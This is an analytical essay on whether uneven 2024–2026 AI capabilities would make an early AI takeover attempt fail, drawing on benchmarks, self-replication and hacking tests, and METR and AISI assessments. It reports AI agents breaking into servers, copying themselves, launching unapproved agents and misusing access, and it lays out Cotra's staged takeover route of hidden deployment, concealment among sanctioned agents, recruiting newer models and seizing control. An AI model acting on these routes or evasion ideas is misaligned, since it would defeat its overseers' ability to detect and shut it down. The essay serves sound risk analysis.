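# Would the uneven abilities of 2024–2026 AI models make an early takeover attempt fail?

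## What an uneven capability profile is, and what a takeover attempt would need

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence system gains control that people cannot reverse. Much of the older writing on the subject described a system better than humans at everything that mattered. But the leading models of 2024 to 2026 match or beat experts in much of programming, mathematics, computer hacking and factual recall, while doing worse at long unsupervised work, recovering from their own mistakes, judgement against opponents and physical tasks. An uneven or "jagged" capability profile is this mix of expert performance on some tasks and failure on others that most people find easy.

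A takeover attempt is an AI system's effort to gain control that people cannot reverse. An early attempt is one by a system that still has the marked weaknesses of the 2024–2026 models. Whether an early attempt would fail depends on which abilities it would need and whether the system could compensate for the ones it lacks.

### Measuring unevenness

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, who found that people's sense of which tasks were hard did not match which tasks AI could automate. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a 2026 Google DeepMind preprint by Morris, Altman and colleagues, gives the phrase a measurable definition. A model is jagged when it performs at expert level on many challenging tasks but fails at others that are simple for most people.

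On this definition, a model's abilities are uneven only in comparison with human abilities. No person is equally good at everything, so Morris and colleagues compare a model with a population, either of ordinary adults or of experts. A model would count as even if its strengths and weaknesses followed the human pattern, or if it was worse than people at every task by the same margin.

To build a profile they take a list of tasks. For each task they subtract the average human score (μ) from the model's score (x) and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores (σ), a measure of how widely people differ from one another:

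z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of +1 puts the model ahead of roughly five people in six, if human scores follow a normal distribution. They then cap each value at some limit C in both directions, for instance 3, so that one enormous score cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped values across all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z − z̄)² ]

J is zero for a perfectly even model and cannot exceed C.

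The worked example uses two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 13.2 on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. Its z-score was therefore 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, a z-score of −1.02. The index J for the pair is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro, the next model in the line, improved slightly in mathematics (z = 2.29) and much more on the puzzles (z = 0.47), so J fell to 0.91.

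Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few to describe a model. The baselines also differ, since the mathematics score is relative to experts. The cap also hides differences that would matter in a takeover attempt if great strengths could make up for weaknesses. At C = 3, a model slightly better than nearly all humans at finding software flaws gets the same value as one that finds them thousands of times faster.

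### Why the unevenness may last

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, doubts that AI models' weaker abilities will soon catch up with their stronger ones. Many people who expect rapid progress also expect this gap to close. Toner gives four reasons for her doubt in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025.

One reason Toner gives is that some work is easy to check. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, which are plentiful in mathematics and code. Nobody has a comparable signal for business strategy, where results may take years to appear. Another reason is that some work depends on context that is hard to give a model. A programmer can paste in a code base, but Toner describes a colleague who manages university finances by knowing which guidance is out of date and whom to call about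 an exception, and little of that is written down. A third is that some work involves opponents. A scientist's assistant works among people who want it to succeed, whereas a military system faces an adversary with strong incentives to mislead it. The last is that some work is physical. Much laboratory work consists of building a part, finding that it does not quite fit and building another.

She also gives an example of how odd the failures can be. In AI Village, a public project that gives models computers and a shared goal, a Gemini model sold some merchandise online. It then wrote a blog post about the technical bugs that had held it back, all but one of which were its own misplaced clicks.

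Two of Toner's reasons apply directly to takeover, because a system seeking control would face opponents and would often work in places where nobody has written the context down. But she says explicitly that AI could remain uneven and still eventually surpass people at most or all things, and that it could cause severe disruption before then. Her argument also doesn't establish how long any one gap will last. Morris and colleagues also expect jaggedness to endure, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked. The word was still in use in November 2026, when Mollick described Anthropic's newest model as "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence), as the blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

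### Two results from 2026

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, according to an OpenAI table reproduced by the software company Vellum. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the score to 98%.

Three months earlier, XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong had released *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 ordinary computer jobs such as filing an expenses claim from receipts, bank records and emails. The median job takes a person about 1.6 hours. The best agent at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them. Agents usually failed because they lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked the user, or skipped the final check. They seldom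 failed at clicking or coding. The models XLANG Lab examined spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors.

That 20.6% counts only tasks completed in full. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, a task is fully completed when every checkpoint passes, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints met. The same agent had a partial score of 54.8%, so comparing a later model's partial score with the 20.6% would not measure progress.

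Full completion has risen since June. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard of Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark, the top entry in late November 2026 was Claude Opus 5 at 44.33%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39.25%. A second entry for Opus 5, with the same listed settings, scored 31.43%, and the leaderboard has no explanation for the gap. Anthropic reported 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 on a revised set of tasks from August, according to Vellum. Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, warns that the June and August releases differ in both tasks and grading, so their scores are not directly comparable. The leaderboard also had no entry for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the best current score may be higher. The best agents seem to have gone from finishing about a fifth of the jobs to around two-fifths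 within half a year.

The mathematics score and the 20.6% come from different models, so together they describe the state of the field rather than any one system. Steel.dev lists a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a subset of OSWorld 2.0 tasks that runs offline.

Models finished fewer of the longer jobs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24% of jobs that take a person under 45 minutes, but no model that XLANG Lab plotted finished any job of more than 163 minutes. Researchers often summarise this kind of decline with a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model itself may need only minutes for a task that takes a person four hours. The 80% time horizon is the length it completes four-fifths of the time, which is shorter because success falls as tasks grow. A horizon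 also depends on the kind of work. For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the 50% horizon on OSWorld 2.0 jobs must have been well under 45 minutes, however long it was in programming.

### Four events that people run together

Arguments about takeover often slide between four different things, and "fail" means something different for each.

| Event | What happens | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | An AI system acts outside the limits its operators set, whatever its aim | A safeguard blocks the act, or the act has no effect |
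| Rogue deployment | A set of AI agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission | People find the agents and shut them down, or the agents run out of money, computers or workable plans |
| Takeover attempt | An AI system deliberately tries to gain lasting control that people cannot reverse | The effort ends with people still able to undo what the system gained |
| Lasting control | The system keeps that control, year after year | Control that looked permanent lapses, because people win it back or the system cannot maintain what it runs on |

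An AI agent can take an unauthorised action without seeking power. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent uploaded a software project as its user had asked and unknowingly published a secret access key with it. If the operator had forbidden agents to publish such keys, this would count as an unauthorised action.

The four events also need not happen in order. A rogue deployment might aim only to stay switched on, and a takeover attempt could begin inside an approved deployment, while the system was doing its assigned work with the access it had been given. Evidence about one event is therefore weak evidence about another. A model that breaks out of a test environment has shown that it can take an unauthorised action, but not that it could hold on to power. People just as often make the reverse mistake of concluding that a model would never attempt a takeover because it could not keep power stations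 running. That inability is only a reason to doubt that the model could keep control afterwards.

A takeover attempt fails if the system does not end up in lasting control, but a failed attempt can still do great harm. A system that shut down a region's electricity for a month, or helped to release a dangerous pathogen, might kill a great many people without gaining lasting control. Destruction also requires fewer abilities than control. For example, disabling a power grid may take only one successful attack, while running one takes skilled work every day.

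### Three ways abilities can combine

Suppose a plan needs several abilities. Let a₁ to aₙ be scores between 0 and 1 for how well each ability meets the plan's demands, and let R be the plan's result. How much a weakness matters depends on the rule that combines the scores into R.

Under the minimum rule the lowest score sets the result:

R = min(a₁, …, aₙ)

A weak link is an ability that a plan needs, that the system lacks, and that no other ability can replace. Improving the system's other abilities therefore does not make the plan work.

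Under the product rule all the scores multiply:

R = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

A traveller with five connections, each with a 90% chance of running on time, has a 59% chance of making them all. Making one connection certain raises that only to 66%, because a delay on any of the other four can still spoil the trip.

Under the maximum rule the best score suffices:

R = max(a₁, …, aₙ)

Someone locked out of a house needs one open window. It does not matter how firmly the others are shut.

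Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's steps to get its overall chance of success assumes that the steps fail independently. The OSWorld 2.0 results show how large the error can be when they don't. A task there has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the best agent at launch met 54.8% of them. If the agent had met each checkpoint independently with that probability, it would have completed a whole task less than once in ten million tries. It completed one in five. Successes cluster, presumably because an agent that has understood a job tends to get most of its parts right. Multiplying guessed probabilities for the stages of a takeover will likewise give too low an answer if the stages share causes of success.

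Real plans usually nest the rules. A plan has several needs, and it must meet all of them, but there may be several ways to meet each one:

R = the minimum, over all needs, of the best available way to meet that need

Substitution here means using a strong ability to build or buy a missing one, or to manage without it. A weakness becomes a weak link when none of these is possible. For example, a person with a bad back who has to get a piano down the stairs can ask friends or pay movers, so the bad back would stop the move only if the person had no friends to ask and no money.

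Two models can have the same jaggedness index, J, even if one lacks something money can buy and the other lacks something nothing can replace. On catastrophic risk, Morris and colleagues lean towards the minimum rule. They argue that complex attacks rarely rely on one narrow skill, and that a very jagged system may be a specialist that still depends on people to fill its gaps, which arguably makes it less likely than a smooth one to escape human control. They call for empirical research on this. Under the nested rule, one thing to test is whether the system can pay or deceive people into filling those gaps, because the need for human help gives protection only if it cannot.

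## The case that the weak areas would make an early attempt fail

People who expect an early attempt to fail usually argue from a missing ability. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. To gain lasting control, a system would need several abilities together.
2. Current systems fall far short in at least one of them.
3. Nothing those systems have can replace the missing ability in time.
4. So an early attempt by such a system would fail.

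The conclusion follows from the three premises by the minimum rule from the previous section, and the third premise rules out substitution. The words "in time" matter because a system that needed years to build what it lacked would probably be replaced by a newer model first.

### Abilities that have to work together

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defends the first two premises with more institutional backing than any other source. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, guided the report, which came out in February 2026. It uses the term "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is close to lasting control, although a system could escape control without ruling anyone.

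The report lists seven abilities a system might need: carrying out plans despite obstacles, deceiving people, inferring what they believe and want, recognising its own situation (including whether it is being tested), evading oversight, persuading people, and making and maintaining copies of itself. Bengio and colleagues call the list incomplete and say that experts disagree about which combination, at what level, would be enough. The first premise is widely accepted but vague, because there is no agreed list to check a given model against.

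Their judgement on the second premise is firmer. Loss of control would require a system to combine several abilities in sequence, over long periods and in real settings, and they judged that the systems of the time could not do this. A model might deceive a tester in one experiment and draw up a good plan in another, yet be unable to keep up a deception through a plan lasting months. In laboratory studies, models had shown rudimentary versions of the worrying behaviours, but typically either the models failed in basic ways or researchers detected the behaviour. On longer tasks, agents lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles.

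Some of this evidence was already old. The report's chart of replication skills covers Claude Sonnet 3.7 (released in early 2025) and GPT-4o (2024). Models have since become better at hacking. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both simulated attacks. It completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. If the 32 steps were independent, a 60% success rate would require the model to get each one right about 98.4% of the time.

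In hacking, at least, a model can now carry out a long sequence of steps. But the tests began with the attacker already inside the network, and AISI cautioned that its evidence does not show how models would perform against defended company systems. The conditions about long periods and real settings still apply.

### Which abilities are missing

*Progress Report* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, gives more direct evidence of where the models are weak. For its assessment of February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR's researchers access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. The researchers used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to finding a way to mimic sunlight.

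The agents were strong where progress is easy to verify. They could rebuild existing software, find security flaws and make code run faster, completing projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In the MirrorCode benchmark, agents recreated some complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code, which would take people weeks. They did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or modelling adversaries.

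Toner's account of jaggedness would predict this pattern, which matters more for takeover than most known weaknesses. A model that is bad at visual puzzles may never need to solve one to take power, but it would have to either escape the notice of the people who would resist it or outmanoeuvre them.

"Significantly weaker" does not establish the second premise, because the comparison is with the agents' own excellent performance on software. An agent could be much worse at stealth than at coding and still get past a careless opponent. METR's overall conclusion is stronger evidence. It found that agents inside the companies plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It also expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible in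 the coming months.

That forecast limits how long anyone can rely on the conclusion. The conclusion describes the models of early 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, and a second round would most directly test whether the second premise still holds.

### The self-replication tests

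A system that can copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control is harder to switch off. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations from 2025, breaks this ability into four parts. The system has to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), get money or computing power, install a working copy on new machines, and keep that copy running while people try to regain control. AISI drew up the list with a version of fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method that works backwards from an event to everything needed to cause it.

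According to AISI, a model that fails any component task probably cannot replicate, at least if replication would go the way AISI assumes. A developer can therefore cite a failed component as evidence of safety. AISI adds that a model that passes every component may still fail to replicate, so passing them all does not prove danger.

In the first round, AISI tested seven models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of the 20. These scores are generous, because a task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of solving such a task, if its attempts are independent. The models did well with clearly defined interfaces, such as the websites of companies that rent out computing power, but all of them failed a simulated identity check of the kind that financial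 firms use. AISI considered this a significant barrier to models using ordinary banks without human help.

By December 2025 the results were quite different. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions. The tasks were simplified, and in a real attempt the system would have to complete several of them in sequence while avoiding detection. The best models also performed unevenly across the evaluations. They were good at getting money and computing power but struggled to install copies and to keep access to the machines afterwards.

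The unevenness of a model's scores matters more than their average. Suppose a model scored 95% on seven of the 11 evaluations and zero on the other four. Its average would be just over 60%, but it could not replicate at all if any of the four tested an indispensable ability. A model's average can also rise without any improvement in its weakest areas.

Newer results suggest that models have improved at self-replication, one of their weak areas. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 paper from the safety group Palisade Research, reports that models broke into vulnerable servers and installed working copies of themselves, and that the success rate rose within a year from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told *The Guardian* that the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Futurism's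 *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes him, but also quotes experts who doubted that the models could do the same in the real world. One of them compared the test environments to soft jelly. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites a September 2025 paper which argues that a system's autonomy, persistence, objectives and access matter far more than whether it can copy itself.

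Both reactions are reasonable, because they concern different parts of the problem. The experiment is strong evidence that models can install copies of themselves, at least on poorly defended machines. But the 81% success rate at copying doesn't measure how long the copies would last once people started trying to remove them.

The second premise needs only one missing ability, so it can still hold after models gain an ability that was cited as missing. That also makes it easy to defend for too long. Someone might have named passing identity checks as the missing ability in early 2025, installing copies later that year, and persistence in 2026. They would be retreating to a new example each time, even if the latest one was correct.

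### A chain with one weak stage

Some simple arithmetic shows why a single weakness can matter so much. Suppose a plan has six stages, and a system succeeds 95% of the time at five of them and 10% of the time at the sixth. The figures are invented. If the stages are independent, the product rule gives the plan's chance of success:

0.95⁵ × 0.10 ≈ 0.077, or 7.7%

Perfecting all five strong stages multiplies the overall chance of success by only 1.29, raising it to 10%. Raising the weak stage to 50% and leaving the other five alone gives 39%, and perfecting the weak stage would multiply the chance by ten. If takeover depends on the stages in this way, a model's progress in mathematics or coding would not necessarily bring it much closer.

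Real stages may be no more independent than the OSWorld 2.0 checkpoints were, but that matters little here. A plan cannot succeed more often than its least likely stage, so this one cannot exceed 10%, however closely its six stages are linked. By contrast, a plan with six stages at 50% each would succeed 1.6% of the time if the stages were independent, but 50% of the time if they all succeeded or failed together. Wrongly assuming independence is therefore a much smaller mistake when one stage is very unlikely to succeed than when all of them are middling.

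Repeated attempts matter more. If the system can try the weak stage ten times, and each try has an independent 10% chance, it gets through 65% of the time and the whole plan succeeds about half the time. How much this helps depends on what happens after a failure. A system that fails to rent a server can try another company, but a failed attempt to deceive an investigator alerts the investigator. Extra tries are also useless if the system lacks the ability altogether, since it will fail in the same way each time. METR found agents weak at stealth and at judgement against opponents, and a first failure at either may well leave no chance to try again.

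The most problematic assumption is that the list of stages is fixed. The list describes one plan, and the system may choose another. The identity check in RepliBench looked like an obstacle to renting computers, but the models in Palisade's experiment broke into servers instead of renting them, so they had no check to pass. A system that misused the access it already had in an approved deployment might not need to copy itself. In the six-stage example, a different route that worked half the time would raise the plan's chance of success to 39%, even if the system never improved at the original stage. The third premise is vulnerable to such substitutions, and the tests described so far offer it little support because they measure whether a model has an ability, but seldom whether it could manage without that ability.

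A list of the stages a takeover requires can also be too short. Self-replication would give a system more copies of itself, which is far short of control over people. If the plan needed two further stages with a 50% chance each, its chance of success would fall from 7.7% to 1.9%. The estimate therefore depends on who draws up the list, since a sceptic can always add another requirement and a pessimist can always add another way around one.

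The argument avoids this problem only if it is about an ability that every workable plan requires. Holding on to power while people actively try to take it back is a much better candidate than passing identity checks or self-replication, which not every plan requires. A plan could avoid having to do this only by preventing people from trying, which is also hard. METR's finding that agents could not have withstood a determined shutdown therefore supports the argument better than any failed component in RepliBench.

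### Power as well as ability

A system could have all the abilities it needed and still lack the means to use them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They think talk of superintelligence has confused capability with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically little different from their distant ancestors but are vastly more powerful because they have better knowledge and better tools, one of which is AI.

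In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, the fear of losing control involves two steps. AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and with enough power they escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but they argue that people can stop capable systems from becoming powerful. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt this, so they concentrate on giving those systems acceptable goals. The controls Narayanan and Kapoor propose are mostly familiar from other kinds of engineering: audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and limiting each system to the access its task requires. They expect companies to adopt such controls largely out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

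They also expect people to be slow to hand over consequential decisions to AI. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like this, and the regulation that follows them, slow adoption wherever errors are dangerous.

The essay also compares AI with people who have AI of their own, since a takeover attempt would face such people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI alone would be meaningfully more capable than they are. They predict, for instance, that it will not do much better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AISI has found that larger models are more persuasive, but it measured changes in opinion on political issues. Participants gave up nothing by changing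 their minds, so the finding does not settle whether AI could persuade people to act against their own interests.

On this argument, an early attempt would fail because people have not given the model the permissions, money and machinery it would need. The argument would hold even if the model's abilities became perfectly even, so it is more durable than an argument based on any current weakness.

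The best reply is that people are already giving AI systems considerable power, and fastest in places where it matters. AISI examined more than 1,000 public software interfaces that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new ones increasingly let agents act on their own, including by trading and transferring assets. AISI did not verify the publishers' claims, and an available tool is not necessarily widely used. But METR also found agents doing significant engineering work at the companies that build them. An early attempt might well begin inside an AI developer, and the slow adoption of AI in hospitals is a poor guide to what happens there. A system that is good at hacking may also take access that nobody gave it.

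The comparison with AI-assisted people also assumes that their AI is on their side. If the defenders rely on copies of the system attempting the takeover, they may be much weaker than they look. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs separate study, so their optimism does not extend to the systems with the most direct access to force.

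Their argument still largely holds for an early attempt, though. A company can usually withdraw access it has granted. The reply gives good reason to think that a system could start with considerable power inside one organisation, but the system would have to be able to keep that power even if the organisation decided to take it away.

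## The case that strong areas could make up for the weak ones

People who think an early attempt could succeed seldom deny that current models have gaps, but they reject the third premise of the argument for failure, that a system can't make up for its gaps in time with what it already has. A system that is exceptional at hacking or AI research may have several ways to work around its weaknesses.

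An AI system that lacks an ability could choose a plan that does not need it, get the ability from people or other software, help build a more capable successor, or run so many copies of itself that quantity makes up for quality. Under the nested rule, any of these can raise a plan's lowest score without the model getting better. But each option requires something in turn, often one of the abilities the system lacked to begin with.

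### Cotra's route through the AI company

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, set out an argument of this kind in August 2026. She had just helped investigate an attack in which agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The technology newsletter Platformer quotes her as writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how far the agents' behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness compared with the misconduct known six months earlier, rather than giving a probability.

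Ajeya Cotra's route to takeover stays inside the AI company until nearly the end. She explains it most fully in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra* (2026).

| Step | What happens | Ability the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold | Agents start further agents on the company's computers without anyone's approval | Hacking, and enough access to launch new agents |
| Concealment | The unapproved agents go unnoticed among the many that staff have launched | Stealth, and a sense of what people will check |
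| Recruitment | The company trains better models, and the hidden group brings them in | Getting other models to share the group's aim |
| Control of the company | Staff hand over more and more work, until the group in effect decides how the next systems are built | Coordination over a long period, and strategic judgement |
| Hard power | Governments and armed forces have come to depend on the company's models, and the group exploits this | Judgement against opponents, and control of weapons or machines that people have connected to AI |

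Skill with computers is enough for the first step. The later steps, hiding the deployment and gaining control of the company, require stealth and strategic judgement, where METR found agents significantly weaker. Cotra argues that the first agents don't need to do these themselves. They only have to last until the company trains better models, which could then hide the deployment more thoroughly and expand it. Meanwhile, people would keep supplying the computers and training the models as part of their jobs.

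In her six-month forecast, she expected that leading agents would probably be able to establish a hidden, lasting rogue deployment by about the end of February 2027. She did not predict that they would do so, or that a takeover would follow by then, although some readers thought she had. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents might already have this capability, since the difficulty depends on a company's security, and that a dramatic improvement in security could prove the forecast wrong.

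### Choosing a plan that avoids the weak ability

A system that stays on its developer's machines doesn't have to pass identity checks, rent computers or keep copies running elsewhere. It also puts off physical work until late in the plan. At the start it mostly needs skill with software, which is where models are strongest.

AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours, shows how strong AI models are at hacking. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026). It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The six-in-ten result described earlier came from a newer version of Mythos Preview, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber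 capability advancing?* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so the rise from three to six could partly be luck. But the newer version also finished the industrial control simulation, which the older version had failed to finish. The older version had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of that simulation, so its failure was only weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

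These results support the claim that a model could gain a foothold, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it could stay hidden. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI is now adding active monitoring and real-time defence to its simulations, which should show whether the same models can attack undetected.

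So Cotra's plan avoids one weak ability, keeping copies alive in the outside world, by relying on another, staying hidden inside a company. This helps only if hiding is easier than METR's results suggest, and she gives some reasons it could be. Companies already run enormous numbers of agents, and a small unapproved group could get lost among them. The models' unevenness might even help the group hide, because agents make strange mistakes all the time and staff who noticed something odd might dismiss it as another mistake.

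Cotra's own investigation also found evidence against this. The agents she studied barely thought about people. A later group at OpenAI was so conspicuous after gaining administrator access that the security team noticed and quickly shut it down. Cotra thinks the agents were careless because they believed an automated scorer would judge them. The same models, working as chatbots, give people relationship advice and evidently understand them fairly well. Her explanation is plausible, but the investigators could not test it because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved. Stealth also requires an agent to remember to use its understanding of people at every step of a long task.

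Choosing a plan also takes judgement, because a system has to know its weaknesses to plan around them. One that overrates its own stealth may pick a plan that depends on it. Human planners can test an idea on colleagues or in a small trial, but an AI system plotting against its developer could run few realistic trials without risking discovery.

### Getting the ability from people or tools

A system might recruit people to do what it cannot, such as physical work. It would have to pay, deceive or persuade them, and persuasion has become one of the models' strengths, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

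In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either an AI model or a human persuader, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of a control group, who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

The AI competed against strong human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 87 people chosen through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters also had help, since they chose the topics, received pay for about eight hours of preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI beat the tournament winners by 5.6 points and a random group of online workers by 8.2.

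The most informative result came from an attempt to close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost at once, while the debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6).

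The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from delivering a lot of information quickly, and much less from special insight into people. That would help it influence thousands of strangers at once, but would be less useful for winning over one particular engineer, who might need to trust the system for months and would have plenty of time between messages to consult someone else.

In the last experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did. This bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Participants gave real money, so the AI affected what they did and not only how they answered a questionnaire. But many people are glad to have given to a well-known charity. Persuading someone to break the law, or to keep a dangerous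 secret from an employer, would be much harder, and these experiments didn't test anything like it.

Recruits also need managing. Someone has to explain the job, check the work, notice when recruits start to have doubts and replace those who leave. The OSWorld 2.0 agents missed messages and guessed instead of asking, and these habits would also make them bad managers. A system can delegate a task it cannot do, but it still has to be able to tell whether the task was done properly. The same is true when it relies on software tools, which need no persuading but can fail without showing an error.

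Cotra's route largely avoids this difficulty because most of the helpers do not know they are helping. An engineer who installs new computers for the company also adds to the computing power a hidden group might use, and nobody has to recruit or supervise that engineer. But the company can redirect the engineer's work at any time, so the hidden group benefits only while the company's plans happen to suit it.

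### Building a more capable successor

A model that is good at AI research could help produce a model without its own weaknesses. This could fix more weaknesses at once than any other way of compensating for them, and it relies on coding and mathematics, where current models excel. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

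Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its own research its models do. Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026) describes the company's index, which uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to no human involvement (level 5). At level 3, Claude does large pieces of the work under close direction. At level 4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at level 4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached level 5.

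Anthropic was rating itself, and according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), it worked from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI work carries a risk. The rise is large enough that some of it is probably real, but nobody outside the company can yet say how much.

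The share also doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up research. If the tasks that Claude leads took up 26% of research time, completing them instantly would make research only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), with everything else unchanged. Help with the remaining tasks would increase that speedup. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI does all of it.

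Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much help would be enough for the process to feed itself. Better models help researchers find more efficient algorithms, and those make the next models better still. But each improvement also tends to be harder to find than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In their simplest calibration this happens when

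r × u × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. c measures how much a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rises as algorithms improve. Its value of 6.5 means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. u is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the index. With r at about 1 and c at 6.5, u has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

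To estimate u, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers more recently reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. A rate of 15% per point would have required a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so u may be lower than 9%.

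They describe this as a rough calculation. They also expect u to be rising, so an average over the whole period would understate its current value. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, but they do not rule out that it soon will be.

The result is less reassuring about Cotra's route than it looks, because the definition assumes that outside inputs stay fixed, while in reality companies keep adding staff and computers. They would still produce better models without the acceleration, but a hidden group would have to wait longer for them.

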